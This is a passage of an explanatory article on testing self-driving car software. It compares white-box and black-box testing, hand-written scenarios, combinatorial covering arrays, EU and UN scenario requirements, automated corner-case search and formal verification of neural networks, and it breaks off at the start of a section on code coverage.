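# White-box and black-box testing of autonomous vehicles: hand-designed scenarios, automated search and what each costs

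## What do "white-box" and "black-box" mean in testing a self-driving car?

White-box and black-box testing are two approaches to finding faults in software. A white-box tester uses knowledge of the program's internals, such as its source code, while a black-box tester uses only its inputs and outputs. Both terms come from general software engineering. Developers of self-driving cars now apply them to driving software, much of which they test in simulation before using it in real traffic.

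A common argument about testing self-driving cars uses "white-box" and "black-box" in a way that doesn't match their definitions. It takes white-box testing to mean that engineers who know the system write test cases by hand, and black-box testing to mean that an algorithm looks for failures automatically. On this view, only black-box testing scales, because there are far too many traffic situations to cover by hand. The argument has some merit, but it leaves open what has to scale.

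### The parts of a driving system

Most driving systems that researchers test are modular, with separate programs for separate parts of the job. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead. The perception module takes raw data from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and reports a person at a certain position. The prediction module estimates where that person will be over the next few seconds. The planning module computes a path and speed that avoid a collision, and the control module turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. A localisation module tracks the car's own position. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes two platforms with this structure, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo.

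The alternative is an end-to-end system, in which one neural network maps sensor data to driving commands. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts using examples. Nobody writes its rules down, so an engineer can't read the code to find out when the car will brake.

The line between modular and end-to-end designs is not sharp. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the term "end-to-end" overloaded. Early end-to-end systems turned camera images directly into steering angles, but many recent ones keep recognisable stages for detecting objects, mapping the road and predicting movement, and train those stages to improve the final driving plan. Researchers also disagree on how to classify particular systems. Guan and colleagues treat one called TransFuser as end-to-end,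 while *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists it as modular.

Most testing work is still on modular systems. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of the differences between simulated and real tests, counts 29 modular architectures, 8 end-to-end ones and 1 that was a black box or undisclosed. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers, of whom 80 per cent worked on modular systems and 20 per cent on end-to-end ones.

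### What happens in a simulation run

The system under test is the driving software, or the part of it, that a tester examines. The ego vehicle is the simulated car that this software drives. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) describes a simple test run. Two cars drive along a straight highway, and a neural network controls the speed of the rear one, the ego vehicle. At each step the network receives a few numbers, including its own speed, its speed relative to the car in front, and the time headway, which is the gap in metres divided by the ego vehicle's speed. (At 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m, the headway is 2 seconds, the target value in this experiment.) The network returns a command to speed up or slow down, and the simulator moves both cars forward by 40 milliseconds. The run ends after a collision or five minutes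 (7,500 steps), whichever comes first.

Engineers call this closed-loop testing, because each decision of the ego vehicle changes what its sensors pick up next. They can also feed the software recorded data and compare its outputs with stored correct answers. *AD²* (2026) explains that such a model-level test measures prediction errors, whereas in a closed loop the predictions affect the whole system at once. A small steering error that looks harmless on recorded images may carry the car out of its lane over the next hundred steps of a closed-loop test.

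The tester supplies a test case, which *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) defines as the starting state of the ego vehicle together with the full sequence of states of everything that moves around it. The paper uses "scenario" for the resulting record, including the ego vehicle's response. Other authors more often use the word for the description from which a run starts, which can be more or less specific. In *Autonomous Driving*, an explainer from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a concrete scenario fixes every parameter (the front car starts at 30 km/h), and a more abstract one gives ranges (between 25 and 50 km/h).

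A rule called the oracle then decides whether the run counts as a "pass" or a "fail". Under the oracle in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a run passes if the ego vehicle reaches its destination without hitting another vehicle. Other oracles also check traffic rules. An engineer has to write the oracle even if everything else is automated, and a loose one lets bad driving through. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches a green light and can get through at its current speed. The car passes the test, but a careful driver and a reckless one would get the same result.

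Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, put all this in compact form. Let **x** be the sequence of disturbances, that is, everything the tester may vary over time, such as the braking of another car or noise in a sensor. The simulator, with the driving software inside it, turns that sequence into a sequence of states:

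**s** = f(**x**)

A safety property ψ (for instance, "the ego vehicle never touches a pedestrian") divides the possible state sequences into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A failure is any **x** for which f(**x**) violates ψ, and falsification is the search for such an **x**. A white-box tester has a usable description of the driving software inside f, while a black-box tester can only run f on any chosen **x** and look at the result.

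### What the tester can see

In ordinary software engineering, the two terms refer to the information a tester uses to derive tests. *The Integration of Machine Learning into Automated Test Generation* (2022) describes white-box approaches as those that use source code to select inputs, such as an input that makes the program take a particular branch of an if-statement. Black-box approaches use documentation, requirements and other material about what the program should do. The review adds that white-box approaches do not require domain knowledge, which is nearly the opposite of the common argument that white-box testing relies on engineers' expertise.

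Corso and colleagues define the terms a little differently. They call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A white-box system can be described analytically or in a formal modelling language, and a grey-box system lies in between. The complexity condition matters a great deal for self-driving cars. One form of formal verification proves certain properties of a small neural network from its weights, but a network with millions or billions of weights is generally too large for this. Such a network therefore counts as a black box even for the company that trained it and has every weight.

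A driving system can be a black box for different reasons. According to *Exiting the Simulation* (2022), most systems from industry are closed to outsiders because their makers want to protect intellectual property. A system can also be too opaque to interpret, as with the large network. Testers can also choose to treat a system as a black box. Baidu publishes Apollo's source code, but Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, relies only on the outcomes of test runs. Corso and colleagues also allow for this choice when knowing the design would not help.

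A test method can be white-box under one definition but not the other. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) describes an earlier method that looks for inputs that activate as many of a driving network's neurons as possible. The paper calls this method white-box, and it meets the access definition because the tester has to read values inside the network. But the method does not require anyone to understand the network, which might still be too complex to reason about in the sense of Corso and colleagues. The access definition is easier to apply when comparing test methods, because it depends only on whether a method uses internal information.

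Grey-box testing uses some information about the system's internals. In a modular system, the tester might record the messages that perception sends to planning without opening either module. End-to-end networks offer fewer options. Among the end-to-end testers surveyed by Liao and colleagues, 65 per cent reported black-box testing, 50 per cent grey-box testing and none white-box testing (multiple answers were allowed). Liao and colleagues suggest that the grey-box answers may refer to tools that estimate which input features influenced an output, or to checks on the activity of intermediate layers. Only about 20 people answered, so the exact percentages mean little, but the absence of white-box testing is what one would expect for systems whose internals are so hard to read.

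### Who picks the tests

In both white-box and black-box testing, either an engineer or an algorithm can choose the next test. In manual scenario design, an engineer chooses it from experience or a list of requirements, while in automated search, an algorithm chooses it based on earlier results. The common argument wrongly equates manual with white-box and automated with black-box.

| | An engineer picks the tests | An algorithm picks the tests |
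|---|---|---|
| **The tester uses internals** | A test written after reading the planner's code | A search guided by code coverage |
| **The tester uses only behaviour** | A hand-written catalogue run on a sealed system | A search guided by how close each run came to a crash |

In the first combination, an engineer might read the planner's code and find that the car overtakes only if the vehicle ahead drives slower than 8 m/s. She then writes one test with that vehicle at 7.9 m/s and another at 8.1 m/s, because faults tend to occur at such boundaries. Without the code, she would have had no reason to pick those two speeds.

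A search guided by code coverage also needs access to the code, but engineers don't have to design each test. Coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have executed. Vitorino, Dias and colleagues (2023) reviewed general software testing in *Constrained Adversarial Learning and its applicability to Automated Software Testing* and found that most of the white-box automation they covered works as a search. Typically a genetic algorithm starts from random inputs, keeps those that reach new parts of the code, and recombines and alters them to produce the next batch. The neuron-activating method that Sharif and Marijan describe applies the same idea to neural networks.

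Kuutti and colleagues present their method as automated black-box testing and compare it with "manual" testing, which uses a hand-written catalogue. In the manual tests, people defined the types of manoeuvre for the lead car, including emergency manoeuvres, and the computer varied details such as top speed at random. These were also black-box tests, because they used no information from inside the neural networks being tested. The manual and automated tests ran on the same two networks and differed in who picked the tests.

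Zhou's experiment with Apollo is an example of the last combination. After each run, the algorithm receives one number, the smallest time to collision during that run. Time to collision is the distance between the two cars divided by the speed at which they are closing. The algorithm then changes the scenario to try to lower that number. Random testing, which Fraunhofer also classes as a black-box technique, doesn't need an engineer for each test either, but it draws every input independently, without using results from earlier runs, so it is not a search in this sense.

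Hand-written scenarios are often black-box tests in the software sense of the term. Liao and colleagues asked separately about access to the system and about the source of the test scenarios. Among people who test whole modular systems, 90.24 per cent used black-box testing and 71.79 per cent used knowledge-based scenarios, which rest on expert knowledge. If roughly the same people answered both questions, well over half of them must have used both, though not necessarily in the same test.

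Calling knowledge-based testing white-box has some basis. Vitorino and colleagues describe white-box testing as testing from the developer's point of view, by someone who knows both the system's inner workings and its "domain constraints". But they are describing software in general, and those constraints are largely about which inputs a function can accept. Knowing that drivers tend to cut in sharply just before a motorway exit is knowledge of traffic, and a tester can have it without seeing the code. Automated searches use such knowledge too, as when *AV-FUZZER* (2020) combines a genetic algorithm with knowledge of vehicle dynamics. Zhou uses "white-box" for systems with known internal mechanisms, and says that most existing methods for speeding up tests assume such systems.

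This mix-up makes comparisons hard to interpret. Comparing an engineer who reads the code with an algorithm that uses only the car's behaviour changes two things at once. If the algorithm finds more failures, we can't tell whether automation helped or whether the code was of no use.

### Four meanings of "scales"

The word "scales" has a similar problem. It can refer to at least four quantities, and a method that handles growth in one well may handle growth in another badly.

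One consideration is how much more work engineers must do to run more tests or to test a new version of the software. *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles*, which draws on interviews with experts, reports that many of them struggle to turn a condition they want to test into a scenario that a simulator can execute. Even once the scenario is scripted, the vehicle's own behavior may prevent the condition from occurring. For example, if an engineer wants to test how the car handles a narrow gap, the car may brake early and the gap never arises. New software adds to the work, and *AV-FUZZER* notes that vendors such as Baidu release updates weekly.

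"Scales" can also refer to the number of possible situations. Zhou's scenario has two cars on a straight, dry road in clear daylight, and only four parameters: the two speeds, the distance between the cars and the deceleration of the one in front. Varying these in fairly coarse steps gives 60,480 concrete scenarios, and a fifth parameter with ten values would make it 604,800. If the other car may also change its behaviour from moment to moment, each scenario becomes a sequence of choices, and the number grows far faster. Automation does not reduce this number, so a method should be judged by how well it finds failures when it can try only a tiny fraction of the cases.

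Access to internals makes the most difference to how well a testing method scales with the size of the driving system. Corso and colleagues write that formal verification often has difficulty with large problems because it considers every possible execution. Vitorino and colleagues raise a related doubt about coverage-guided search, which may be no more feasible than random testing on a large enough program. A black-box method avoids this difficulty because it runs the software without analysing it. This seems to be what Corso and colleagues mean when they write that black-box validation is often the only feasible option for large, complex systems. The same survey also names scalability as a major challenge for black-box algorithms, but there the difficulty is the number of possible states rather than the size of the software.

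Testing also takes computing time. At an assumed one minute per run, a single simulator would need 42 days to work through Zhou's 60,480 scenarios. The automated tests by Kuutti and colleagues took 100,000 runs, or more than 8,000 simulated hours, for two cars on a straight road. Simulated hours are not the same as hours of computing, since a simulator may run faster or slower than real time. An automated search usually saves engineers' hours but needs more simulator runs, so a comparison that counts only the engineers' hours or only the runs will be biased.

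## Why does designing tests by hand not scale?

Engineers who design scenarios by hand turn what they know about traffic into tests that a simulator can run. An engineer preparing tests for a car that will drive itself on motorways, for example, reads crash records and the traffic law of the countries where the car will operate. She also checks the known weaknesses of earlier versions and the car's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. Lou, Deng and colleagues surveyed 100 people who had worked on driving software for *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021). Most said that their scenarios came from common traffic scenes and driving experience, and over half also drew on public datasets.

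### From a crash record to a test

Suppose the records contain many crashes in which a slower car pulled in front of a faster one. The engineer writes, "On a straight motorway, a slower car moves from the next lane into the ego vehicle's lane, a short distance ahead." *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of description a functional scenario. The engineer turns it into a logical scenario by choosing two parameters and giving each a range. The gap between the cars when the slower one cuts in is 10 to 60 m, and the ego vehicle is 0 to 15 m/s faster than the other car. One concrete scenario would be a gap of 30 m and a speed difference of 10 m/s.

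She still needs a pass criterion. "No collision" is too strict, because nobody can avoid a car that swerves in just ahead at a much lower speed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, draws the line with some simple physics. It assumes that the ego vehicle needs 0.1 seconds to start braking and another 0.3 seconds to reach full braking, after which it loses 6 m/s of speed every second. While the brakes build up they do about half their work on average, so the total delay amounts to 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 seconds. If the speed difference is v (in m/s), the smallest gap (in metres) at which the ego vehicle must still avoid a crash is

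d = 0.25v + v²/12

The first term is the distance that the ego vehicle gains on the other car during the delay. The second is the distance it gains while braking down to the other car's speed. (The regulation states the same condition as a time to collision. It measures this when the other car is 30 cm into the lane, and the condition applies only if that car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.)

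At a speed difference of 12 m/s, the formula gives 3 + 12 = 15 m. The engineer can use this threshold to choose her concrete scenarios. A collision is a failure if the gap is 16 m, but at 14 m the rule no longer requires the car to avoid the crash, though she may still want to know how hard it hits. Over the whole range of gaps and speed differences in this example, the car has to avoid a collision in about 96 per cent of the area, and the exempt cases all combine short gaps with large speed differences. For a shuttle with standing passengers, the regulation assumes much gentler braking, which raises the 15 m to about 32 m.

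One advantage of a test like this is that anyone can check why it exists. If the car fails at 16 m, the engineer also knows what happened on the road, which requirement the car missed and roughly by how much. She can show the result to a regulator or a colleague who has never seen the code.

After the developers fix the fault, they can also rerun the test on every later version to check that the fault has not returned, which is called regression testing. Lou and colleagues report that each change to the driving software may require running hundreds of test cases, far too many to repeat with a real car. One developer they interviewed said that he reruns his stored simulation scenarios automatically.

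### Which scenarios regulators require

Regulators like hand-written scenarios for the same reasons, and several rules and standards list them. ISO 34502, an international standard published in 2022, gives guidance on using scenarios to evaluate safety on motorways and similar roads. It sorts dangerous situations by whether the difficulty lies in perceiving the surroundings, in the behaviour of other traffic or in controlling the vehicle. It is not a law, but a regulator or customer may ask a manufacturer to follow it.

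The EU regulation, in force since 2022 and last amended in March 2026, is legally binding. Its minimum set of scenarios covers lane changes, turning and crossing, emergency manoeuvres, entering and leaving a motorway, toll stations and automated parking, where relevant to the vehicle's operating conditions. Some entries have exact numbers. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h, for instance, must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h.

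The amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds a detailed list of tests for automated valet parking, in which a car finds its own way to a parking space. One test uses the smallest road user that the system can detect. The tester places it in the car's path in up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or within the first metre of a ramp's constant slope. The car has to stop, then continue once the path is clear.

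The United Nations adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. The rules take two legal forms with the same technical requirements. One is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article from the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, according to the database GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026) show that China, the EU, Japan and the United States were among those that voted for the global technical regulation. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption, but countries still have to write a global technical regulation into their own law. Bennett Jones expects Canada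 to update its standards over the coming years.

The UN rules rely less on a fixed list than the EU regulation does. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March 2026 that the drafts put more weight on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after launch and the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Authorities can run tests to check this argument. According to the European Commission's explanation of the draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), the scenarios for these tests depend on the particular system, its operating conditions and the claims in its safety case.

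Passing every test listed in the EU regulation is only a minimum. Manufacturers must also generate their own scenarios to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations", and must document how they did it. They may use expert knowledge or data.

### How many tests it would take to try everything

An engineer can test the cut-in thoroughly when it has only two parameters. Steps of 5 m give 11 values for the gap, and steps of 1 m/s give 16 values for the speed difference, which makes 176 concrete scenarios. At 30 seconds each, one simulator can run them all in about an hour and a half.

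But a cut-in on a real motorway has more than two parameters. Zhong and colleagues describe a model that sorts them into five layers: the road, fixed infrastructure such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, and the weather and light. For the cut-in, the engineer might add the ego vehicle's speed, the time the other car takes to change lanes, how hard it brakes afterwards, its size, the curve of the road, the grip of the surface, the rain and the height of the sun. With ten values for each of these ten parameters, there are 10¹⁰ (ten billion) concrete scenarios. At 30 seconds each, running them all would take about 9,500 years on one simulator, or nine and a half years on a thousand.

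Even very restricted problems produce such numbers. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a car at one type of T-junction with one other vehicle, leaving out other types of junction to keep the number of combinations practical. They identified 12 ways in which the two paths could cross, and described the surroundings by eight factors, such as fog density and road friction, with six levels each. That gives about 20 million situations, which would take about 19 years to test at 30 seconds each. Song, Engström and Runeson (2021), in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, also conclude from a literature review, a focus group and interviews that covering every possible scenario is infeasible.

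We can rule out exhaustive testing from this arithmetic, but we can't work out how many tests are enough, because the total depends heavily on the size of the steps. Using five values per parameter instead of ten reduces the ten billion scenarios to fewer than ten million, which a thousand simulators would finish in under four days, even though the road is just as complex as before.

A few tests can cover many scenarios if neighbouring scenarios tend to have the same outcome. In the cut-in formula, a car that can't stop in time with a gap of 14 m can't with 13 m either, so a few tests along the boundary between passing and failing are enough to predict the outcomes across a large area. Neural networks are less predictable. A perception module might recognise a white lorry with the sun at 10 and at 20 degrees above the horizon but miss it at 14. If failures occur in such small pockets, widely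 spaced tests will usually miss them.

### Covering every pair instead of every combination

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests needed by assuming that most failures depend on the values of only one or two parameters. If so, the tester doesn't have to run every combination, as long as every pair of values, for every two parameters, occurs together in at least one test. A table of tests with this property is called a covering array.

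Take three parameters with two values each. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Gap | Speed difference | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 m | 5 m/s | wet |
| 2 | 16 m | 12 m/s | dry |
| 3 | 40 m | 5 m/s | dry |
| 4 | 40 m | 12 m/s | wet |

Every pair of columns contains all four combinations of values. For example, the short gap occurs once with a wet road and once with a dry one.

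The savings grow quickly with the number of parameters. In the example with ten parameters and ten values each, any two parameters have 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of values. One test contains only one of those pairs, so the suite needs at least 100 tests. Mathematicians have shown that exactly 100 cannot work for this many parameters, but a simple construction does it with 121. Pretend that each parameter has eleven values, numbered 0 to 10, and label each test with two numbers a and b, which also run from 0 to 10. In test (a, b), parameter number i (from 0 to 9) takes the value

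(a × i + b) mod 11

where "mod 11" means the remainder after dividing by 11. Because 11 is a prime number, for any two parameters and any two values there is exactly one choice of a and b that produces both values together. Every pair therefore occurs once. The eleventh value doesn't really exist, so the tester replaces it with any of the other ten wherever it turns up. The 121 tests take one simulator about an hour, compared with 9,500 years for the full set.

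The four-test table above shows how such a suite can miss a failure. Suppose the car can brake at only 5 m/s² on a wet road, instead of 6. With a speed difference of 12 m/s it then needs 3 + 144/10 = 17.4 m, so it crashes if the gap is 16 m. All four tests in the table still pass, because 15 m is enough on the dry road and the wet-road tests have either a longer gap or a smaller speed difference. The crash happens only when a short gap, a large speed difference and a wet road occur together, which is one of the four combinations the table leaves out.

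A tester can instead cover every combination of values for any three parameters. With ten values per parameter, this takes at least 1,000 tests, or a little over eight hours on one simulator. Doing the same for any four parameters takes at least 10,000 tests, or three and a half days. Both are far fewer than the ten billion runs needed to test every full combination, so the number of combinations is a weaker argument against designed tests than it first appears.

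Other gaps are harder to close by adding tests. A covering array uses only the values the tester listed, so it can miss a failure at a sun height between two of them. Behaviour that changes over time is also hard to cover. If the other car may brake, speed up and brake again, each of those moments needs its own parameters. The tester also chooses the whole suite before the first run, so a near miss in test 40 doesn't lead to more tests of similar situations.

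### Where the engineers' time goes

The argument that designing tests by hand takes too much labour rests on practitioners' reports. Lou and colleagues interviewed ten developers from ten companies for 30 to 60 minutes each. They then sent out 1,978 questionnaires to check and extend the findings, and received 100 complete responses. Although the study's title suggests an industrial focus, 54 per cent of the respondents worked at universities or research institutes.

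Of those surveyed, 65 per cent found it cumbersome to build scenarios with the tools simulators provide. In an example from Lou and colleagues, a simple cut-in takes 258 lines of code in OpenScenario, a standard format for describing traffic situations. The code is so long because the format lets the engineer specify every detail of the movement. The work is slower still on a closed test track, where two interviewees said that setting up and running the scenarios often took between two weeks and a month.

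However, labour grows with the number of functional scenarios, which is much smaller than the number of concrete ones. Once an engineer has written the cut-in, a short script can change the gap and the speed difference to produce all 176 variants, so the engineer does not have to write 258 lines for each of the ten billion scenarios.

The number of functional scenarios also grows. The EU regulation's guidance on deriving scenarios lists 10 things that other vehicles may do, 3 for pedestrians and 6 for cyclists, making 19 events in all. If two different events may happen at once, as when a car cuts in while a cyclist crosses, there are 171 pairs. With three at once, there are 969 combinations, and an engineer writing one every working day would need almost four years to finish. Some combinations make no sense on a given road, and newer tools, including language models that draft scenarios,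 may save much of the typing. But someone still has to work out how the participants should move so that they meet at the right moment.

That last step gives practitioners the most trouble. *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* interviewed 13 experts, ten from industry and three from research institutes, about cars that can drive without a human ready to take over. The 31 challenges include any that at least one expert raised, so inclusion alone is little evidence that a problem is common. However, 11 of the 13 experts mentioned the problem of cars avoiding the situation to be tested.

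In the cut-in example, the engineer wants to test a gap of 16 m at a speed difference of 12 m/s, so she scripts the other car to move over when the gap has shrunk to 16 m. But the ego vehicle detects the other car drifting towards the lane marking and slows by 4 m/s before that car crosses it. The speed difference is now 8 m/s, for which the formula gives a required gap of only about 7 m, and the ego vehicle passes the test easily. The report records a pass, although the intended conditions never occurred. A test driver at the wheel could have held the speed and forced the tight cut-in. One of the experts in *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* complained that he could no longer do this, because the vehicle was now in control.

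The engineer could make the other car slow down too, to restore the speed difference of 12 m/s, but then the other car may behave as no driver would. She could also accept that early braking is good driving and count the run as a success in a different, easier situation. Either way, she has to look at what happened in the simulation. She has to do the same with a covering array, because its table may contain every pair of values even if the car avoided some of them during the runs.

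### What happens when the software changes

Each new version of the driving software has to pass the old tests again. Rerunning 300 scenarios of 30 seconds each takes only two and a half hours on one simulator, and no engineer needs to be present.

Hand-designed tests are expensive to keep valid. One expert in *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* explained that people have to adapt test implementations by hand whenever details of the system change. This work is tied to particular tools, and moving to a different simulator causes further problems because simulators interpret the same scenario file differently.

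A new version may also brake earlier than the old one, so a cut-in that used to produce a gap of 16 m no longer does. The test still passes, but without testing the situation its author intended. To catch this, someone has to check the actual gap and speed difference in each run, or write code that does.

A fixed suite also becomes less informative over time because developers repair the failures it finds, until the car passes every test. *ANTI-CARLA* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) examined a driving program that steers by camera and had scored 100 per cent on the original benchmark of the simulator CARLA, so developers could no longer use that benchmark to find its weaknesses. An automated tool then varied conditions such as rain, cloud, time of day and traffic density, and found a range of situations in which the program failed.

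The usual remedy is to add tests, for instance after each fault found on the road. The suite and the work of maintaining it then grow with every release, and nobody has a good rule for when the suite is large enough. One expert in *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* said that the industry still needs to formalise when it has tested enough.

### Situations nobody wrote down

Better tools could reduce the labour and upkeep, but they would help less with situations that engineers fail to think of. One developer interviewed by Lou and colleagues described test drives on Californian highways during which the car had trouble telling lane markings apart at sunset. His team had not expected this when they ran their scenario-based tests. Anyone could have written a test for it in a few minutes once the problem was known, but until then the height of the sun was just one of countless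 details that might matter.

Engineers sometimes anticipate a situation but miss what makes it dangerous. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco left many traffic lights dark, and a number of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street and held up traffic. Waymo had prepared for this. By its own account, its cars treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm before they drive on. With so many lights out at once, the requests piled up and the cars waited. A hand-written test with one car and one dark traffic light would probably have passed, because it wouldn't have included the other cars asking for help at the same time or the staff answering them.

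Regulators can also name only the situations they have thought of. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers should cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, meaning those a careful person could have predicted, and its guidance even includes shopping trolleys rolling into the lane. One proposal made during the work on the UN rules, described on GlobalAutoRegs, would let an approval authority point out situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence and ask for tests of them. This second review helps, particularly if the assessor has seen other companies' failures, but it still misses any situation that neither the manufacturer nor the assessor thought of.

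Rare and dangerous situations of this kind are called corner cases, and researchers mostly look for them with automated methods. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies, of which 87 identify or generate corner cases. The studies that try to identify them usually combine a search algorithm with a simulator.

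A search algorithm can combine known factors in ways no engineer would think to test, such as a short gap on a wet bend behind a lorry. It has no such advantage when a relevant factor is missing from the search. Lou and colleagues point out that search methods need prior knowledge to define what the algorithm may vary and how to score the results. To find the sunset problem, an algorithm would have needed an engineer to make the sun's height a parameter, and a simulator that shows glare on the lane markings as a real camera would see it.

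## What does access to the system's internals add, and what limits it?

In one simulated drive, Baidu's Apollo had to cross from the rightmost lane to the leftmost to reach its destination, but it stayed in its lane and never arrived. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) traced the fault to a condition in the planner's code that allows a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes are less than 3.8 m apart. On this road the measured distance was 3.88 m. Without access to the code, a tester would have seen only that the car failed to change lanes.

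Access to a system's internals can help a tester explain failures like this one, choose tests, and sometimes prove that a certain failure can't happen. Most methods that use this access are automated.

### Proving that no failure exists

Test runs can reveal failures, but Corso and colleagues point out that a tester who can only run the system might need a prohibitively large or even infinite number of runs to prove that it never fails. Formal verification can give such a proof by reasoning about a mathematical model of the system.

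Model checking describes the system as a set of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose a model of a motorway gives each car 200 possible positions, 3 lanes and 40 speeds. One car has 24,000 possible states, and two cars have 24,000² = 576 million. The model checker starts with the permitted starting states and works out every state that could come next, for every action the other driver might take. It adds the new states to a list and repeats the step for each of them. If a collision appears on the list, the checker can trace the steps that led to it. If the checker runs out of new states without finding a collision, no sequence of actions in the model leads to one.

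The checker needs to examine each state only once, which is far more efficient than simulating every sequence of actions. A driver who can brake, hold speed or accelerate at each of 50 moments has 3⁵⁰ possible sequences, or about 7 × 10²³, but many of them pass through the same states.

But the number of states grows rapidly as the model gets larger. Adding a third car raises it from 576 million to about 14 trillion, and a fourth raises it to about 3 × 10¹⁷. The driving software adds more states, since a single 32-bit variable can have more than four billion values. Model checkers can handle larger models by grouping similar states together, but a large enough model will still have too many states to check.

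A proof also covers only what the model includes. If the model assumes that other cars never brake harder than 8 m/s², the proof doesn't cover a car that brakes at 9. The engineer has to state precisely what the software must do, and *Exiting the Simulation* notes that verifying driving software is difficult partly because nobody has a formal definition of "correctness" for driving. "The cars never touch" is easy to write as a formula, but it is too strict because some cut-ins make a collision unavoidable. "Give way when a careful driver would" is closer to what people want but much harder to formalise.

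### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The inputs of a neural network vary continuously, so a verifier can't list them all. Instead, it calculates limits on the output for a whole range of inputs at once. Take a tiny network that receives the car's distance from the lane centre, x, between −1 m and 1 m, and returns a speed reduction, y, in m/s. It has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

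y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the speed reduction must never exceed 1.5 m/s. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. That limit is too loose to prove the property because it assumes both neurons could reach 1 for the same x, which is impossible. The verifier therefore splits the range of x at zero. If x is positive, h₂ is zero and y is at most 1. If x is negative, h₁ is zero and y is again at most 1, so these two short calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

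In a large network, the splitting takes a lot of computation. Each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce over a billion. Much of the progress in this field has come from calculating tighter limits, which leave fewer neurons to split.

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines tight limits with splitting and runs on graphics processors.

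The largest network in the 2026 competition is an image classifier with 138 million weights. Its inclusion doesn't show that verifiers can handle networks with millions of weights, because a problem can be included without any tool having solved it. The competition has only 18 problems about this network, with an average time limit of 20 minutes.

The number of weights is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark contains networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs. Another has two vision transformers (a type of network for images) with only about 70,000 weights each but 3,072 inputs. Its proposers kept them small because transformers are so hard to verify. These transformers classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The property to prove is that the label stays the same if every colour value changes by at most 1/255, the smallest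 step in an ordinary digital image. A developer of self-driving cars would more often want to know what happens when a pedestrian wears a dark coat, which is hard to express as a range of pixel values.

One of the competition's benchmarks adds a second network that generates a camera image from five numbers. One number sets the distance to a vehicle ahead, and the other four vary the surroundings. The verifier checks whether, for small ranges of these numbers, the distance estimated from the image stays close to the distance that was set. This covers more realistic changes than pixel noise, but the proof applies only to images that the second network can generate.

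All these problems concern a single output. On the road, each decision changes the next input, so a proof about a whole drive also has to include how the car and the traffic move. In one competition benchmark of this kind, the task is to verify whether a controller network with 275 weights keeps a small drone stable, using a simplified model of its flight. For now, formal verification seems best suited to small parts of a driving system, such as a controller that uses a few numbers to decide when to brake.

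Even a finished proof can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds its numbers, which can change the answer in borderline cases. The verifier may also contain mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. Building a verifier no longer takes a large team. Two people had an AI model write the code for the 2026 runner-up over two months.

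### Measuring what the tests have exercised

Coverage only shows the tester which parts of a program no test has reached. If no test has executed a branch, any fault in it will remain hidden.

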